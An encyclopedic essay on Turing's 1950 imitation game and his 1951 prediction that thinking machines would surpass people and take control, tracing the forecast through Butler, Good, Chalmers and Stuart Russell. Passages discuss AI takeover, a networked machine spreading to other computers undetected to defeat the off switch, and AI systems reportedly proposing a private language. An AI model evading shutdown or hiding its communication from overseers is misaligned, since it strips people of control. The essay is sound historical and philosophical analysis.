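# Turing's 1951 prediction that machines would surpass human thinking, and the Turing test as a criterion of intelligence

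## Turing's writings and talks on thinking machines, 1947 to 1952

Alan Turing (1912–1954) was an English mathematician who described the general-purpose computer in 1936, before anyone had built one, and helped design and program Britain's first electronic computers after the Second World War. Between 1947 and 1952 he argued, in print and on the radio, that such machines could come to think. Two of his claims from those years are still disputed. In a 1950 paper he proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with the question of how well a machine could pass for a human being in typed conversation. He called this the imitation game, and the version with a machine in it later became known as the Turing test. In 1951 he said that thinking machines, once they existed, would soon surpass human powers, and that people should expect the machines to take control.

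The claims come from six texts that Turing prepared for different audiences: mathematicians, his employer, philosophers and radio listeners. Only one appeared in print in his lifetime. This is probably a major reason the conversation game became famous and the forecast did not.

### Six texts in five years

The mathematics behind these writings and talks dates from 1936, when Turing imagined a machine with a scanner and an endless tape divided into squares. The scanner reads one square at a time and then prints, erases or moves along the tape, following a fixed table of instructions. One such machine, the universal machine, can do the work of all the others because it can follow another machine's table written on its tape. In October 1945 the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), a government institute in London, hired Turing to design an electronic version of the universal machine, the Automatic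 Computing Engine (ACE).

Turing (1947), in *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, described a planned computer to the London Mathematical Society. He wanted a machine that could learn from experience, and he thought this was possible because a computer can alter its own stored instructions. He also asked for fair play for machines that sometimes answer wrongly, since mathematicians who blunder while trying out new methods get another chance from their colleagues. Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, which collects these texts, describes the talk as the earliest known public lecture to mention computer intelligence. MIT Press first printed the lecture in 1986.

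In 1948 Turing wrote a technical report for the NPL, "Intelligent Machinery", which Copeland regards as in effect the first manifesto of artificial intelligence. Turing compared an infant's cortex to an unorganised machine that suitable training can organise, and he ended the report with a first, restricted version of the imitation game. The report was not published until the late 1960s. Turing became disenchanted with delays at the NPL and by the end of 1948 had left for the University of Manchester, where the mathematician Max Newman had set up a Computing Machine Laboratory.

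Geoffrey Jefferson, Manchester's professor of neurosurgery, opposed the idea of thinking machines. In June 1949 he told the Royal College of Surgeons, "When we hear it said that wireless valves think, we may despair of language." Turing (1950) replied to him in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, published that October in *Mind*, the leading British philosophy journal. The paper made the imitation game famous. In it, Turing proposed the game as a criterion for thinking and replied to nine objections. It is the only one of the six texts that a contemporary could look up in a library. Turing's friend Robin Gandy, a logician, later described the paper as propaganda more than a penetrating contribution to philosophy. Gandy remembered that Turing wrote it quickly and with enjoyment, and read passages aloud to him, sometimes with a giggle.

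Turing (1951) next spoke on the radio, giving the talk *Can Digital Computers Think?* on the BBC's highbrow Third Programme. He said it was not altogether unreasonable to describe digital computers as brains, and he expected that someone would eventually find a programme to make a computer behave like a brain. Towards the end he asked where people would stand if a machine came to think more intelligently than they do. The BBC broadcast the talk on 15 May and repeated it on 3 July. It was part of a series on automatic calculating machines in which Newman and other British computing pioneers also spoke. According to his mother, Turing did not listen to the first broadcast but did "pluck up courage" for the repeat.

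The sentence about machines taking control comes from a different talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951). In it, Turing questioned the common belief that nobody can make a machine to think for them. He argued that machines could simulate the behaviour of the human mind very closely, including its mistakes, and, in a few lines at the end, that they would soon surpass it. He gave the talk to The '51 Society, a BBC Home Service discussion programme produced in Manchester. A guest spoke and a panel then discussed the subject; the regulars included Newman, the philosopher Michael Polanyi and the mathematician Peter Hilton. Copeland and the archive at King's College, Cambridge, which holds the typescripts, both date the talk only to about 1951.

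*Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952) is a radio discussion between Turing, Newman, Jefferson and Richard Braithwaite, a Cambridge philosopher of science, who chaired it. Turing restated his test, with a jury replacing the single interrogator, and said he was not trying to define thinking. According to Copeland, the BBC recorded the discussion on 10 January 1952 and broadcast it on 14 and 23 January. *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, a site by Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges, reports that the BBC kept no recording of this discussion or of Turing's May 1951 talk, so only the scripts remain.

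The scripts of the May 1951 BBC talk and the 1952 discussion first appeared in print in 1999, in a volume of the series *Machine Intelligence*. The Heretical Theory was published earlier. Turing's mother, Sara, included it, with some errors, in her biography of him, which the Cambridge firm Heffer published in 1959. The journal *Philosophia Mathematica* printed it in 1996, and the 1999 volume included a corrected edition from the typescript. Thousands may have heard the prediction in 1951, and after 1959 anyone could read it in the biography. But a philosopher or computer scientist who followed the professional literature would have met the test in *Mind* and had no particular reason to come across the prediction. Even Copeland, who did more than most to get these texts published, wrote of the passages on machines taking over, "No doubt this is comic-strip stuff", before crediting Turing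 with a profound grasp of what computers might become.

Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, finds the line of argument behind Turing's prediction in his texts for every year from 1947 to 1951, and reads its irony as satire with a serious purpose.

### What a digital computer was in 1950

The word "computer" could still mean a person who did calculations, and Turing explained the digital computer by comparing it to one. A human computer works on paper and follows a book of rules, with no authority to depart from them in any detail. The machine's store holds information, as the paper does, and also holds the rules in coded form. Its executive unit carries out single operations, such as multiplying two numbers. Its control makes sure that the machine follows its instructions correctly and in the right order.

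Turing's sample instruction, 6809430217, means that the machine should add the number in position 6809 of the store to the number in position 4302 and put the result back in position 4302. The last two digits, 17, specify the operation. Other instructions are conditional. For example, if a given position holds zero, the machine should go to an instruction elsewhere in the store, and otherwise carry straight on. Conditional instructions let a machine repeat the same few steps until something changes. Turing compared this to a mother who wants her son to call at the cobbler's every morning until her shoes are ready. She can ask him each day, or she can put up one notice in the hall and have him destroy it when he comes home with the shoes.

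The Manchester laboratory ran the first programme on a stored-programme electronic computer on 21 June 1948. The programme was seventeen instructions long and did a mathematically trivial job, and the rival team at the NPL greeted the news with hilarity. By 1950 the laboratory had a larger machine, with 64 magnetic tracks and eight electronic tubes for storage. Turing put its capacity at about 165,000 binary digits, or roughly 20 kilobytes. He calculated that a hundred sheets of paper, each with fifty lines of thirty digits, would hold about as much as three such machines.

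People used the Manchester computer for calculation. A mathematician planned the whole procedure beforehand and was pleased when nothing unexpected happened. Turing wrote a programme for it that answered any number with another number, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the next one. That was about as close as the machine came to surprising its users. No computer in 1950 could hold a conversation, even a poor one. Turing's confidence came from an argument about what digital computers are. He did not claim to have based it on the performance of existing machines, which could not have supported it.

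### Universality, and the argument from the brain

Turing's argument depends on universality, the property that one digital computer, with enough storage and time, can imitate any other calculating machine. The *Mind* paper gives the exact version, which concerns what Turing called discrete state machines. These move by sudden jumps from one definite state to another. His example is a wheel that makes a third of a turn every second unless a lever holds it, and that lights a lamp in one of its three positions. A small table gives the next position for each present position and lever setting. Anyone with the table can work out everything the wheel will do. A digital computer can do the same, and if it works fast enough, it can show the same output as the wheel at the same moments.

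The same reasoning applies to a machine with any number of states, whether it has three, like the wheel, or about 2 to the power of 165,000, like the Manchester machine. It follows that, speed and storage aside, no one needs to build a new machine for each new computing job, because one computer can do them all with a different programme for each. Turing concluded that all digital computers are in a sense equivalent.

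In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing told his listeners that a digital computer could replace any machine that takes in data and later prints out results, though not a bulldozer or a telescope. It would do this by calculating what the other machine would print in given circumstances and printing the same thing. If any machine deserves to be called a brain, he argued, then so does a computer programmed to imitate it. And if real brains, in animals and people, are a sort of machine, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a real brain.

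Turing said openly that listeners could reasonably challenge several of the assumptions here.

The most serious difficulty is that the argument covers only things whose behaviour someone could in principle predict by calculation. Turing admitted that nobody knew how to do this for a brain, and that the astronomer Arthur Eddington had argued from quantum mechanics that no such prediction is possible even in theory. He did not refute Eddington. Later in the talk, when discussing free will, he mentioned that a machine could use something like a roulette wheel or a supply of radium, or could simply look random to anyone who did not know how it was built. This suggests a partial way round the difficulty, since a machine might behave like a brain without predicting what any particular brain will do next.

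The computer also needs enough storage. Turing thought that imitating anything as complicated as the human brain would take a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer. By his figure for that computer's storage, this would be about 16.5 million binary digits, or about two megabytes. He did not explain how he arrived at the factor of a hundred.

Turing told his listeners in May 1951 that existing machines were probably fast enough. He sounded less confident about time in the discussion of January 1952. Newman remarked that one could write a routine to analyse chess completely in an hour or two, but that it would take thousands of millions of years to produce a result. Turing agreed that all the real technical difficulty lay in the time factor.

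Even if all three assumptions hold, someone still has to write the programme. Turing compared this to writing a treatise about family life on Mars while stranded on a desert island, without enough paper and without knowing what to write. Imitating a more complicated brain takes a longer programme and a bigger store, but not a more complicated kind of computer. This result is useful because it places the whole difficulty in the programming, where Turing expected something close to teaching to help, but it does not show how to begin.

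Turing moved between saying that the computer would *behave like* a brain and saying that it would *be* one. Given the argument's assumptions, universality establishes only the first claim. Whether behaving like a brain is enough for something to think is a separate question, which he had addressed a year earlier in *Mind*.

### The rules of the imitation game

Turing opened "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950) with the question of whether machines can think. He rejected defining "machine" and "think" by how people commonly use the words, because the answer would then have to come from something like a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. He replaced the question with another, which he introduced through a guessing game for three people.

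1. Three people take part: player A, who is a man, player B, who is a woman, and an interrogator, whose sex does not matter. The interrogator sits in a separate room and knows the two players only as X and Y.
2. The interrogator puts questions to X and Y. They type their replies, ideally over a teleprinter, so that their voices give nothing away. An intermediary who repeats the questions and answers will also do.
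3. The man tries to make the interrogator decide wrongly. If a question comes about the length of his hair, he can invent a woman's haircut. The woman tries to help the interrogator and probably does best to tell the truth. She can insist that she is the woman, but the man can type the same thing.
4. At the end the interrogator must say which of X and Y is the man and which is the woman.
5. A machine then takes the man's part, and the game goes on as before.

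Turing replaced "Can machines think?" with the question of whether the interrogator will decide wrongly as often when the machine plays as when the game is played between a man and a woman. The machine therefore only has to deceive the interrogator as often as the man did in the first version, not every time. Later in the paper Turing had a man take B's part, and readers have generally understood the game as a contest between a machine and a human being, either of whom the interrogator may take for the human.

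Turing called the hidden players witnesses. They may boast of their charms, strength or heroism, but the interrogator cannot demand a practical demonstration. Turing wanted to separate intellectual capacities from physical ones, and saw no point in penalising a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions. He admitted only digital computers as machines, but this restriction is much less drastic than it looks because digital computers are universal. He asked whether some imaginable digital computer would do well in the game, not whether the computers of 1950 would. In its final form, the question was whether one particular computer would do well if given enough storage, a suitable increase in speed and an appropriate programme.

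In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, and the witness declines, claiming never to have been able to write poetry. The interrogator then asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. After about thirty seconds the witness answers 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. Next comes a chess problem with only three pieces on the board, and after fifteen seconds the witness announces a mate with the rook. Turing did not comment on the arithmetic error at that point, but a slow and slightly wrong answer is what a machine posing as a person ought to give, and the rules allow it.

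### A forecast and a criterion

The game and the 1951 prediction both rely on universality, but they are different kinds of claim. Turing's prediction to The '51 Society that machines would outstrip human powers was a forecast of what machines will be able to do and what will follow for people. Events can confirm or refute it however people define "intelligence". In proposing the game, he was recommending a kind of evidence. Events alone cannot show whether he was right about that, because the dispute is over what an observer would be entitled to conclude from a good performance.

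Either claim could be false and the other still true. If typed conversation turned out to be poor evidence of thinking, machines might still overtake people in mathematics, engineering and political strategy, and the forecast would have come true. If machines reached the level of an ordinary person and improved no further, the forecast would be false, but the game might still be a good way to recognise machines that think.

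Turing acknowledged that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and he called this a very strong objection to the game. Such a machine could surpass every human being at intellectual work and still lose the game by doing a long sum too quickly. Winning would show only that a machine had matched a man's skill at passing for someone else.

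## The case that thinking machines would soon surpass people

Turing spent most of his talk to The '51 Society on how someone might build a thinking machine, and only the last few sentences on what would follow. His prediction depends on that design, because it required a machine that could keep improving after its makers had finished building it.

Turing claimed that a machine's output could deserve about as much attention as a human mind's, though he admitted that he could not make this claim exact. It would not be enough for a machine to produce every true statement sooner or later. People already knew how to build one that printed all possible statements, but about half of them would be false, so nobody could rely on any of them. A machine elaborate enough to do well on a fixed range of tests would not satisfy him either, because it would give itself away by repeating the same sort of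 mistake, and argument could not correct it. He wanted a machine that started out fairly simple and learned from experience.

### The learning machine

Turing's learning machine has no hands or feet, does not eat and has no desire to smoke. It communicates by typewriter and spends most of its time playing chess, Go and possibly bridge. Its memory is a chronological list of every statement it has made or received and every move and card it has played. It finds things in this list using what Turing called "indexes of experiences". One index might list words alphabetically, with the times at which they came up. Another might hold patterns of pieces on a board.

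The machine makes a choice in three steps:

1. It looks up features of the present situation in its indexes.
2. The indexes lead it to similar situations in its memory, to what it chose then, and to whether the outcome was good or bad.
3. It compares the favourable and unfavourable cases and, at first, simply takes the option with the most votes in its favour.

Suppose the machine is considering an exchange of queens and finds three earlier games with a similar pattern on the board. It exchanged queens in all three, and two of them turned out well. The exchange gets two votes, and the machine makes it unless another move gets more.

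Turing expected this crude rule to be enough to make progress, since engineers sometimes solve problems by checking only whether one quantity rises or falls with another. Much later in its education, the machine could use an index to investigate the rule and work out a better one. It could also store important parts of its own past states, and begin to remember what its thoughts had been.

To learn in this way, the machine needs a way to tell good outcomes from bad ones. Turing proposed giving its teacher two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. Over time the machine would come to treat other things as desirable or undesirable because they had often accompanied one key or the other. For example, it might find certain angry expressions so ominous that the teacher no longer had to "apply the cane". The scheme resembles modern reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its choices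 in response to rewards and penalties.

Turing worried that someone could cheat by arranging the lessons so that they automatically built up a structure planned in advance, which he thought almost as bad as hiding a man inside the machine. He therefore proposed that the teaching be done by a highly competent schoolmaster with no detailed knowledge of the machine's inner workings. The mechanic who built the machine may keep it running, but he may not teach. If he suspects a fault, he may put the machine back to an earlier state and ask the schoolmaster to repeat the lessons from there. Turing meant this arrangement as a test of the mechanic's honesty and did not expect anyone to use it while the machine was still experimental.

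The last component is a tape of random digits, with 0 and 1 in equal quantities, which the machine uses in making its choices. Because of the tape, two machines with the same schooling can turn out differently. An experimenter can also steer a machine by fixing some of the choices that the tape would otherwise settle. In Turing's example the experimenter fixes ten of them. An ordinary machine has a chance of one half of making each of these choices in the same way, so its chance of matching all ten is

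(1/2)^10 = 1/1,024.

If the experimenter gives 1,024 ordinary machines the same education, then on average one of them will make all ten choices by luck and develop about as far as the fixed machine. The chance that at least one will do so is about 63 per cent. If twenty choices were fixed instead of ten, each ordinary machine's chance of making them all by luck would be about one in a million. Turing warned that the comparison could not be accurate, because "degree of development" is a subjective idea and the fixed machine may also have been lucky in its other choices. An experimenter who does not know which ten choices to fix could instead teach about a thousand machines and keep the best.

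Turing had no working example of such a machine. He thought that education would in practice be essential to produce a reasonably intelligent machine in a reasonable time, and said that the human analogy alone suggested this. In a 1951 letter quoted in *Passed the Turing Test* (2024), he called the gap between what machines and brains can do "largely a quantitative matter", although people might still fail to find the right programme.

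### The closing passage, and the BBC talk

Towards the end, Turing asked his listeners to assume "for the sake of argument" that these machines were a genuine possibility. He said that building them would meet great opposition unless people had become much more tolerant since Galileo's day. Intellectuals would be afraid of losing their jobs, but he thought they were probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do in trying to match the machines' intelligence. Once machine thinking had started, he said, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He therefore thought that people should, at some stage, "expect the machines to take control", and he cited Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* for how this might happen.

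Two years earlier, *The Times* had quoted Turing as saying that a machine might enter any field of the human intellect and "eventually compete on equal terms". In 1951 he expected machines to go well beyond equal terms not long after machine thinking started. He gave no date for that start in the talk, so even a two-hundred-year wait for the first thinking machine would not have counted against his prediction. He also gave no timescale for the machines' taking control, which he expected to happen "at some stage".

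Turing was more cautious in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, his BBC talk of the same year. He said that a thinking machine *might* think more intelligently than people do, and that people would then feel greatly humbled as a species, even if they could keep the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments. He compared this with the possibility that pigs or rats might supersede us, which he thought hardly anyone would deny in theory. He said people do not worry about that because they have lived with these animals for so long without seeing their intelligence increase much. He thought the danger from machines was much closer, "remote but not astronomically remote".

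The two talks are consistent about time. When Turing called the danger remote, he was including the wait for the first thinking machine. The Heretical Theory covers only the period after that, and someone can reasonably expect a long wait for the first machine and then expect machines to surpass people quickly. The talks differ more over control. On the BBC, Turing left open whether people could keep control by turning off the power, but he told The '51 Society that people should expect to lose it.

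His nephew, Dermot Turing, has since argued that the switch would not work. Information Age's *Alan Turing's nephew issues warning about artificial intelligence* reports his view that a machine able to communicate with other computers could spread around the world, so switching off one computer would not stop it. A switch was a more plausible safeguard in 1951, when a computer was one large machine in one building. But to escape the instant it was invented, as Dermot Turing claims it would, the machine would need both a network and the ability to get into other computers and run on them without anyone noticing in time to stop it.

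### Butler's *Erewhon*

The English author Samuel Butler (1835–1902) spent five years in New Zealand as a young man. In June 1863 he published an article, "Darwin among the Machines", in a Christchurch newspaper under the name Cellarius. In a preface to his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, he traced the book back to that article. The novel's narrator visits an imaginary country whose people destroyed most of their machines long ago, after a scholar persuaded them that machines would supplant the human race. Three chapters, "The Book of the Machines", set out the scholar's argument.

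*Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a history of ideas about evolving machines, explains this argument. Machines make nearly all other machines, so they have something like a reproductive system, although it works through people. People and machines evolve together, and the market drives this because people have an economic interest in making better machines, including better machines for making machines. In *Erewhon*, Butler feared that this would harm humanity, because machines live as parasites on their designers and exploit people's preference for material over spiritual interests.

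A takeover of this kind can happen without a rebellion. People give machines more and more to do because each step benefits them, and eventually they cannot manage without the machines. Turing offered no other account of how machines would come to control people, so his claim that they would depends heavily on the reference to Butler. Butler's account also weakens the connection between intelligence and control, because people could come to depend in this way on machines much less intelligent than themselves.

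Some readers take the *Erewhon* reference as a sign that Turing was joking, but his BBC talk is difficult to read as mockery of people who were anxious about machines. In it, right after the remark about the pig and the rat, he said that the new danger was much closer and "certainly something which can give us anxiety". According to an Oxford University Press blog article, *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he was satirising 1940s newspapers, which had warned that "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control". He did enjoy teasing the press, and told it that another machine would better appreciate a sonnet written by a machine. But the article combines the *Erewhon* reference with the remark about the pig and the rat, though they come from different talks, and it quotes the word "remote" without "not astronomically remote".

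Proudfoot (2015), in *Mocking AI Panic*, also finds gentle mockery in the talks, and thinks that Butler was ridiculing the opponents of machinery when he wrote of stopping mechanical progress. But she thinks Turing's humour was partly serious, since he seemed almost to welcome a humiliating lesson for the human race. *Passed the Turing Test* finds more seriousness in the talks, interpreting them as partly a warning to people about their own dominance over nature, and as expressing Turing's fear that those in power would try to undermine intelligent machines to keep their power.

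Turing's humour does not show that he disbelieved what he said. If *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* is right that Butler himself feared what machines might do to people, *Erewhon* was also a strange book to cite to show that such fears are silly.

### The argument in steps

Turing did not set out his reasoning as a list. Put together from the two talks, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine can imitate the behaviour of a human mind.
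2. A fairly simple machine can reach that point by learning, in a reasonable time.
3. Nothing fixes the limit of machine intelligence at the human level.
4. Machines have lasting advantages over people, since they do not die and can sharpen their wits on each other.
5. Therefore machines will surpass people soon after they begin to think.
6. Greater intelligence brings control.
7. Therefore, at some stage, machines will take control.

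Turing defended the first premise at length, arguing from universality and replying to objections such as Ada Lovelace's and the one based on Gödel's theorem. To support the second, he sketched a method for building a learning machine and drew an analogy with children.

Turing said very little to support the claim that machines could surpass people. On the BBC he declined to name any human characteristic that a machine could never imitate, but this supports only the claim that machines could match people. A universal machine could also imitate a brain more complicated than a human one, but nobody has such a brain to study. Machines would therefore have to surpass people by learning, and Turing gave no argument that a machine would keep learning once it had matched its human teacher.

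Turing gave the advantages of machines in one sentence, saying that they would not die and that they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. Not dying would help because a machine keeps what it has learned, whereas a person who has mastered a subject dies after a few decades and somebody else has to start from the beginning. But this advantage builds up over generations, and Turing had said that machines would not take long to overtake people. He also did not explain why machines would gain more from conversation than people, who sharpen their wits on each other too.

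Turing could have made a stronger case that machines would soon surpass people with two points he left out of the closing passage. Electronic parts work much faster than nerve cells, so a machine might do a year's thinking in much less than a year. Copying might matter even more. Turing's mechanic can return the machine to an earlier state, so he must have some way of storing that state, and in principle he could load it into other machines. Training one machine would then be enough to educate a thousand.

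Turing asserted the step from intelligence to control without arguing for it, offering only the word "therefore" and the reference to Butler. The step looks doubtful within human societies, where the cleverest people are often not in charge. But his example of the pig and the rat suggests that he was thinking of whole species. The step is more plausible between species, because people control pigs, surely in large part because people are more intelligent.

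### Good's intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied the missing reason to expect machines to surpass people quickly. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, usually dated to 1965 by later writers), he began by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

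Turing did not take this step. His machines improve through lessons, experience and conversation. The closest he came was letting a machine investigate its own rule for making choices, which improves how that machine chooses but does not produce a new design. The difference matters a great deal for the prediction of "not long", because a learner that improves at a steady rate may need a long time to surpass people. If each improvement also makes the next one easier, the learner speeds up.

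Turing expected people to lose control of thinking machines, while Good thought that they might keep it if the machine would help them. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge includes this condition when he quotes the passage in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*.

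### Chalmers's formal version

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's reasoning into an argument with explicit premises. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument is:

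1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Every line is also qualified with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban, so a nuclear war that ended all computer research would not refute the argument. Chalmers measured intelligence purely by behaviour, so the conclusion does not depend on whether the machines are conscious.

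He gives two main reasons for the first premise. The first, which is close to Turing's argument from universality, is that the brain is a machine, people will be able to emulate it, and the emulation will be an AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some foresight, ought to be able to do it much faster.

Chalmers's argument for getting from AI to AI+ relies on an extendible method, which is a method of producing intelligence that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction is not obviously extendible because, as he pointed out, having better sex does not produce more intelligent babies. Emulating a brain may not be extendible either, because beyond a certain point a closer copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning probably is, because people can improve the learning procedure or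 extend the training. This distinction helps repair the weakness in Turing's reasoning. The argument that a computer can imitate a brain gives no reason to expect more than human intelligence, but the learning machine does, if people can keep improving how it learns.

The third premise contains Good's explosion. Let AI₁ be the first system more intelligent than any human, let AI₀ be its creator, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. AI₁ then builds AI₂, which is more intelligent by at least δ. AI₂ builds AI₃, and so on until the series reaches AI++. Chalmers identified the crucial assumption as his "proportionality thesis," that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

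He accepted that the thesis might be false. There might be an upper limit to intelligence, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. Returns might also diminish, so that a gain of 10 per cent in one generation leads to only 5 per cent in the next and then 2.5 per cent. If intelligence can be measured on a scale where such percentages make sense, a steady gain of 10 per cent per generation multiplies it by more than a hundred in 49 generations, but if the gain halves each time, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting point. We can't tell in advance from Good's reasoning which of these will happen.

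Some people doubt that intelligence is a single thing that can be put on such a scale. Chalmers offered them a version of the argument that requires only one self-amplifying ability, such as programming, and other abilities that rise along with it. He counted the capacity to take over the world among the abilities people care about, and he thought many or most of these would grow explosively only to the extent that they correlate with a self-amplifying one. So even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that machines would surpass people, and Turing's claim about control remains unproved.

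Chalmers distinguished the intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, an idea he credited to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If processor speed doubles with every two years of design work, and the designers are themselves programs running on the newest processors, then the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and the total never exceeds four years. Physical limits would eventually stop the doubling. This is the argument from fast electronics that Turing left out. Like Turing, though, Chalmers thought the main obstacle was finding the right programme, not hardware.

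Chalmers complained in 2010 that academics had largely ignored the subject. His paper then attracted 26 commentaries, which he answered in *The Singularity: A Reply*.

### The 1951 passage as a warning

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a standard textbook on artificial intelligence, quotes Turing's closing passage in public talks on AI risk. He did so in New Delhi in February 2026, at a summit run by the Indian broadcaster NDTV. According to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, Russell credited Turing with first asking how people can keep power for ever over entities more powerful than themselves, and said "we do not yet have an answer". NDTV reported separately that he said humanity already seems to be losing control and that the makers of today's systems do not understand them.

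One of Russell's examples was an online forum where AI systems post messages to one another. He said they had invented a religion there and proposed a private language. The forum recalls Turing's idea that machines would converse to sharpen their wits, but a made-up religion is not evidence that the systems became more intelligent by talking.

People who quote the passage tend to drop its qualifications. NDTV's version changes the punctuation so that "at some stage" describes when machines outstrip people, although Turing used those words about machines taking control. It also omits the assumption "for the sake of argument" and the mention of *Erewhon*. An article in *Prospect* magazine about earlier lectures by Russell puts lines from both 1951 talks beside the *Mind* paper, as if Turing had said everything at once, though its author wonders whether Turing was expressing fear at all.

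Most of these corrections don't undermine Russell's use of the passage. Turing said what would follow if people built thinking machines, and Russell's complaint is that companies are spending enormous sums on trying to build them. If they succeed, the period Turing described as "not long" will begin, even though he considered the whole prospect remote in 1951. But the passage doesn't give Russell much evidence that machines would take control, since Turing spent only a sentence on it.

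Russell also asked governments to set acceptable levels of risk. Turing made no such recommendation, and the only precaution he mentioned in either talk was turning off the power.

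## The case against the 1951 prediction

Some critics deny that any machine could surpass people, either because machines only carry out orders or because mathematical logic places limits on machines that do not apply to minds. Others accept that machines may match people but dispute what Turing said would follow. Several of his readers, including admirers, doubt that he meant the passage as a serious forecast.

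### Lovelace's objection

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. According to Gonçalves, the mathematical physicist and computing pioneer Douglas Hartree wrote to *The Times* in November 1946 to object to the phrase "electronic brain", insisting that computing machines "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do". Hartree quoted Lovelace's remark in a 1949 book, and again on the BBC shortly before Turing's talk in the same series.

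Lovelace and Hartree made weaker claims than people usually need when citing them against thinking machines. Hartree wrote in his book that Lovelace's remark did not rule out electronic equipment that would "think for itself", and he called it an exciting question whether such equipment was possible in principle. Turing quoted this in his *Mind* paper and agreed with it. He wrote that Lovelace had no evidence that the machines of her day could think for themselves. He also pointed out that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any digital machine that does think for itself.

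One has to add the word "only" to turn the remark into an objection in principle: a machine can do *only* what we know how to order it to do. Turing answered this version in *Can Digital Computers Think?*. He accepted that a machine can do only what people order it to do, since anything else would be a mechanical fault. But people can give orders without knowing what they will lead to, just as someone can grow a plant from seed without understanding germination. If a programme did something interesting that nobody had anticipated, Turing was inclined to say that the machine had originated something.

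One can object that a machine can surprise people without originating anything, as a roulette wheel does. Turing said in *Mind* that machines often surprised him, largely because he calculated in a hurry and made mistakes, and he expected a critic to attribute such surprises to a creative act on Turing's part. He replied that finding a man, a book or another machine surprising takes as much of a creative act. This reply is weak because it puts machines on a level with books. He made a better point when he wrote that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow from a seed planted by their teachers.

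Whether a machine or its programmers deserve the credit for what it does hardly matters to the forecast. The engineers who built IBM's chess computer Deep Blue could not have beaten the world champion themselves, but their machine did so in 1997. A need for people to supply each new idea would hold machines back, and Turing discussed this possibility too. An idea put into a machine might produce a response that soon dies away, like the sound of a piano string struck by a hammer. An atomic pile below critical size reacts to an incoming neutron in the same way, but in a large enough pile the disturbance keeps growing. Turing thought that most human minds give back less than one idea for each idea they receive, while a few turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could develop an idea in this way, but did not prove that it could. He described this comparison and another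 one beside it as "recitations tending to produce belief".

### Gödel's theorem, Lucas and Penrose

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unproved. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Take a formal system F, which is a fixed list of axioms and rules of proof. A machine can print everything that follows from them, one theorem after another.
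2. Give every formula and every proof in F a code number. Claims about what F can prove then become claims about numbers, and F can express those.
3. Use the code to construct a sentence G that is true exactly when F contains no proof of G.
4. Suppose that F did contain a proof of G. F could then confirm by arithmetic that this proof exists, which amounts to proving that G is false. F would contradict itself.
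5. So if F is consistent, meaning that it never contradicts itself, it contains no proof of G. G is therefore true.

A person who follows these steps and believes that F is consistent can see that G is true, but the machine that prints the theorems of F will never print G. Turing had proved a related result directly about machines. Any machine that answers yes-or-no questions will answer some questions about the behaviour of other machines wrongly or not at all. Some people concluded that minds can do something that no machine can.

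Turing replied in 1950 that nobody had shown the human intellect to be free of such limits. He also thought people give too many wrong answers themselves to be very pleased at a machine's mistakes. Finding a question that one machine can't answer correctly is a triumph over that machine alone, since another machine may be able to answer it.

In his talk to The '51 Society, Turing conceded that every machine would fail on some problems that a mathematician could solve. But mathematicians make mistakes, and he thought this was an unavoidable consequence of their ability to sometimes hit on an entirely new method. This matters for step 5, which applies only if F is consistent. If a machine guesses, tries new methods and sometimes contradicts itself, the theorem does not supply a truth that the machine must be unable to reach. Turing had argued in his 1947 lecture that such theorems rule out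 intelligence only in a machine that is supposed to be infallible, and his learning machine was not supposed to be. His argument removes an obstacle to the prediction, but it gives no reason to think that a fallible machine would find good new methods.

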